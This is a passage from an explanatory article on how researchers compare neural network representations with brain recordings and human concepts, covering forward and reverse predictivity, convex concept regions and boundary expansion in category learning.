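| Extra feature | (x₁, x₂, x₃) | 100% | 67% |

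The third network also represents an unrelated feature, x₃, which its readout does not use. Adding x₃ does not change forward predictivity, because the fit gives it a weight of zero, but it lowers reverse predictivity, because the two neurons carry no information about x₃.

*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) found this kind of asymmetry in real networks by comparing them with the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaque monkeys, a brain region involved in recognising objects. The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and faces, against various backgrounds, plus 300 images of the same objects as outlines, drawings and other artistic variations.

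Models with high forward scores explained about 50% of the variation in neural responses, but the neurons could not predict many of the models' units. Between two monkeys, neurons predicted each other about equally well in both directions. Muzellec and Kar call the units that neurons could predict "common" and the others "unique". The common units were more closely related to behaviour, and York University reports that they predicted human behaviour better.

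The researchers conclude that networks rely partly on features the brain does not use. The result fits that explanation, but a unit could also be unpredictable because unrecorded neurons carry its feature, or because neurons carry it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), a related conference abstract by Muzellec, describes recordings from 288 sites in two macaques, a tiny sample of the cortex. The comparison between monkeys makes a flaw in the method less likely, but similar samples from two similar brains should predict each other about equally well even if both miss the same features. The safest conclusion is that many of the models' features cannot be linearly predicted from the recorded neurons. The evidence also comes from monkeys, so applying it to people requires a further step.

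A high reverse score is not enough either. The difference network in the table reaches 100% by discarding half of what the neurons represent. In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) raised the reverse score of an image network from 12% to 29% by training it to concentrate its activity in fewer directions. The harmonic mean of the forward and reverse scores rose from about 20% to 31%. The paper describes the loss of forward predictivity as modest, but these averages imply that it fell from roughly 60% to 33%. Some of the gain may therefore come from having fewer features to explain, rather than from better agreement with the brain. The experiment covered only one layer of one kind of network.

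The mixed network scores perfectly in both directions, so even perfect scores would not identify the brain's geometry. Similarity matrices are stricter because they compare distances without fitting a new combination of features, but very different models can still get the same score. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, used both methods to compare 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching three-second videos. Models with different designs, training data and goals had nearly the same scores. On the fitted measure, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did.

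Höfling and colleagues then added a test of relationships between brain regions. Activity in one person's primary visual cortex, an early stage of visual processing, resembles activity in some of another person's visual regions more than in others, and this profile is very similar from person to person. A model layer that resembles primary visual cortex should have the same profile. If it predicts every region equally well, it may be useful for prediction but is a poor model of primary visual cortex. On this test, no model matched human brains as well as they match each other, and the V-JEPA 2 video models, which had the highest ordinary scores, often did badly. The test can therefore separate models that have equivalent scores on the usual measures.

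Similar predictions can also come from different kinds of unit. Some regions of the human brain respond selectively to faces, bodies or places, and some units in networks seem to do the same. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* reports that these network units are neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting the corresponding brain regions. A face-selective unit in a network therefore does not necessarily correspond to a face-selective region in the brain.

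Models and brains do share some similarities that need explaining, however. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* measured how often the internal dimensions of each of 162 models recurred in the others. Models with more widely shared dimensions predicted macaque IT activity better, with a correlation of 0.74. The paper suggests that both models and brains develop these dimensions because of the visual world they represent. If so, some of the similarity is genuine, though this would reveal little about the parts of a model that are not shared.

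### Convex concept regions

Another approach is to look for a general property of human concepts inside networks. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts occupy convex regions of a mental space. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If two animals are both cats, anything halfway between them in this space should also be a cat. Convexity would help people generalise from a few examples.

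In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) measured convexity in two ways. For Euclidean convexity, they drew a straight line between the hidden activities of two inputs in the same predicted class, passed ten points on it through the remaining layers, and counted how many were assigned to that class. For graph convexity, they linked each input to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest path between two members of a class. A path that passes through four other inputs, three of them in the class, scores 75%.

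Networks for images, speech, text, human movement and blood cells all had convexity scores well above the level expected from random labels, and the scores generally rose after fine-tuning. Classes that were more convex before fine-tuning tended to be recognised better afterwards, with correlations of 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity. These correlations account for only about 5% and 6% of the variation, though the paper calls the association strong. In a Technical University of Denmark article about the version in *Nature Communications*, Jensen (2025) quotes the study's leader, Lars Kai Hansen, who said convexity "might be a fundamental property that emerges naturally as machines learn".

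Some of this convexity is guaranteed. In the last hidden layer, suppose two patterns of activity, h and k, both have positive scores. A point between them has the score

w·(th + (1 − t)k) + b = t(w·h + b) + (1 − t)(w·k + b)

which is also positive for any t between 0 and 1. As Tětková and colleagues prove, every predicted class is therefore convex there, however the network arranges its inputs. Even a ring around a disc becomes convex in this sense once a network can classify it. High scores in earlier layers are more informative, because nothing guarantees them. But stretching, rotating or skewing a layer leaves Euclidean convexity unchanged, so it cannot distinguish the plain network from the mixed one.

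In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2024) compared the graph convexity of six vision transformers with their agreement with people on the THINGS odd-one-out task, before and after fine-tuning. The two measures rose together through the first half of the layers, but were strongly negatively correlated in the late layers of the fine-tuned networks.

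In the last layer, fine-tuning raised convexity by an average of 27 percentage points but had no consistent effect on agreement with people. In the data2vec base network, convexity rose from 40% to 66% while agreement fell from 41% to 34%, about what guessing among three images would give. In the larger ViT network, both rose. Fitting the original networks to human judgements raised agreement by about 14 points but convexity by only 3. Human concepts and networks may share convexity, but a network can become much more convex without becoming more human-like.

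### More space near the boundary

People can usually tell two stimuli apart more easily when they lie on opposite sides of a category boundary than when they are equally far apart within one category, an effect psychologists call categorical perception. Recordings from animals suggest that neural activity follows a matching pattern, changing faster near the boundary and more slowly elsewhere.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, explain why artificial networks develop the same geometry. If neural activity is slightly noisy, small differences between inputs can get lost. Losing them matters little deep inside a category, where the label is clear, but a lot near the boundary. An efficient classifier should therefore be most sensitive where the probability of a category changes fastest. With one feature x and two categories, the paper's measure of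 how fast this happens, called categorical Fisher information, is

F(x) = P′(x)² / (P(x)(1 − P(x)))

where P(x) is the probability of one category and P′(x) is its slope. For the earlier example of striped patches, with a boundary at 45 degrees and s = 5, F is 0.01 at 45 degrees and about 0.0018 at 60. Distances depend on the square root, so a change of one degree should move the hidden activity about 2.4 times as far at 45 degrees as at 60, relative to the noise.

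Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal prove that minimising the usual classification loss leads to this pattern in wide networks, and more generally when noise is low. They illustrate it with toy tasks and handwritten digits. The greatest expansion can lie slightly to one side of the boundary if the two categories have different spreads.

The theory explains why people and networks both expand space near category boundaries, but it applies to any efficient learner of overlapping categories. Two equally good classifiers should therefore both show the expansion, even if only one is otherwise human-like. Finding it in a network is only weak evidence that the network is a good model of human perception, although its absence would count against the model. The location of the expansion is more informative because it shows which differences matter to the network. Researchers could compare these with the differences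 people notice most easily, but much of any match would follow from people and the network having similar boundaries.

### Human-like and good are different goals

A human-like representation is not necessarily good for a given task. Suppose the inputs fill a square evenly and the correct boundary is its diagonal. A person who uses a rule based on one feature draws a vertical line through the middle and classifies 75% of the inputs correctly. A network that shares that person's rule is more human-like than one that learns the diagonal, but less accurate. Similarly, the language model trained on people's answers to logical rules matched people better but gave fewer correct answers.

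Changing a representation to match human similarity judgements can also remove useful information. Dorszewski and colleagues warn that optimising only for agreement on the odd-one-out task can worsen performance, because the task doesn't require all the information in a representation. For example, picking out a teapot from two dogs doesn't require information about the dogs' breeds, but classifying the breeds does.

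A representation that differs from people's is not necessarily fractured or entangled, because a unified factored representation can contain concepts that people don't have. For example, a network could have a single, well-separated unit for the camera traces that distinguish photographs of pets from those of wild animals. A network could also copy a human representation that stores one concept in several places, so a human-like representation can be fractured. Showing that a representation is well organised requires changing or retraining parts of the network, while showing that it is human-like requires comparing it with people's.

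Which of these matters depends on the purpose. Höfling and colleagues distinguish a tool for predicting brain activity from a model of how the brain computes. A tool only has to predict accurately, even if that takes a flexible fit. A model of the brain also has to reproduce relationships between regions and pass causal tests. Meeting either standard doesn't show whether a network will classify well in a new setting. A "unique" unit might detect a misleading trace of the camera or an early sign of disease that doctors overlook. Its reverse score could be low in either case, so to tell them apart, researchers would have to switch the unit off and measure the network's accuracy on images from other cameras and hospitals.
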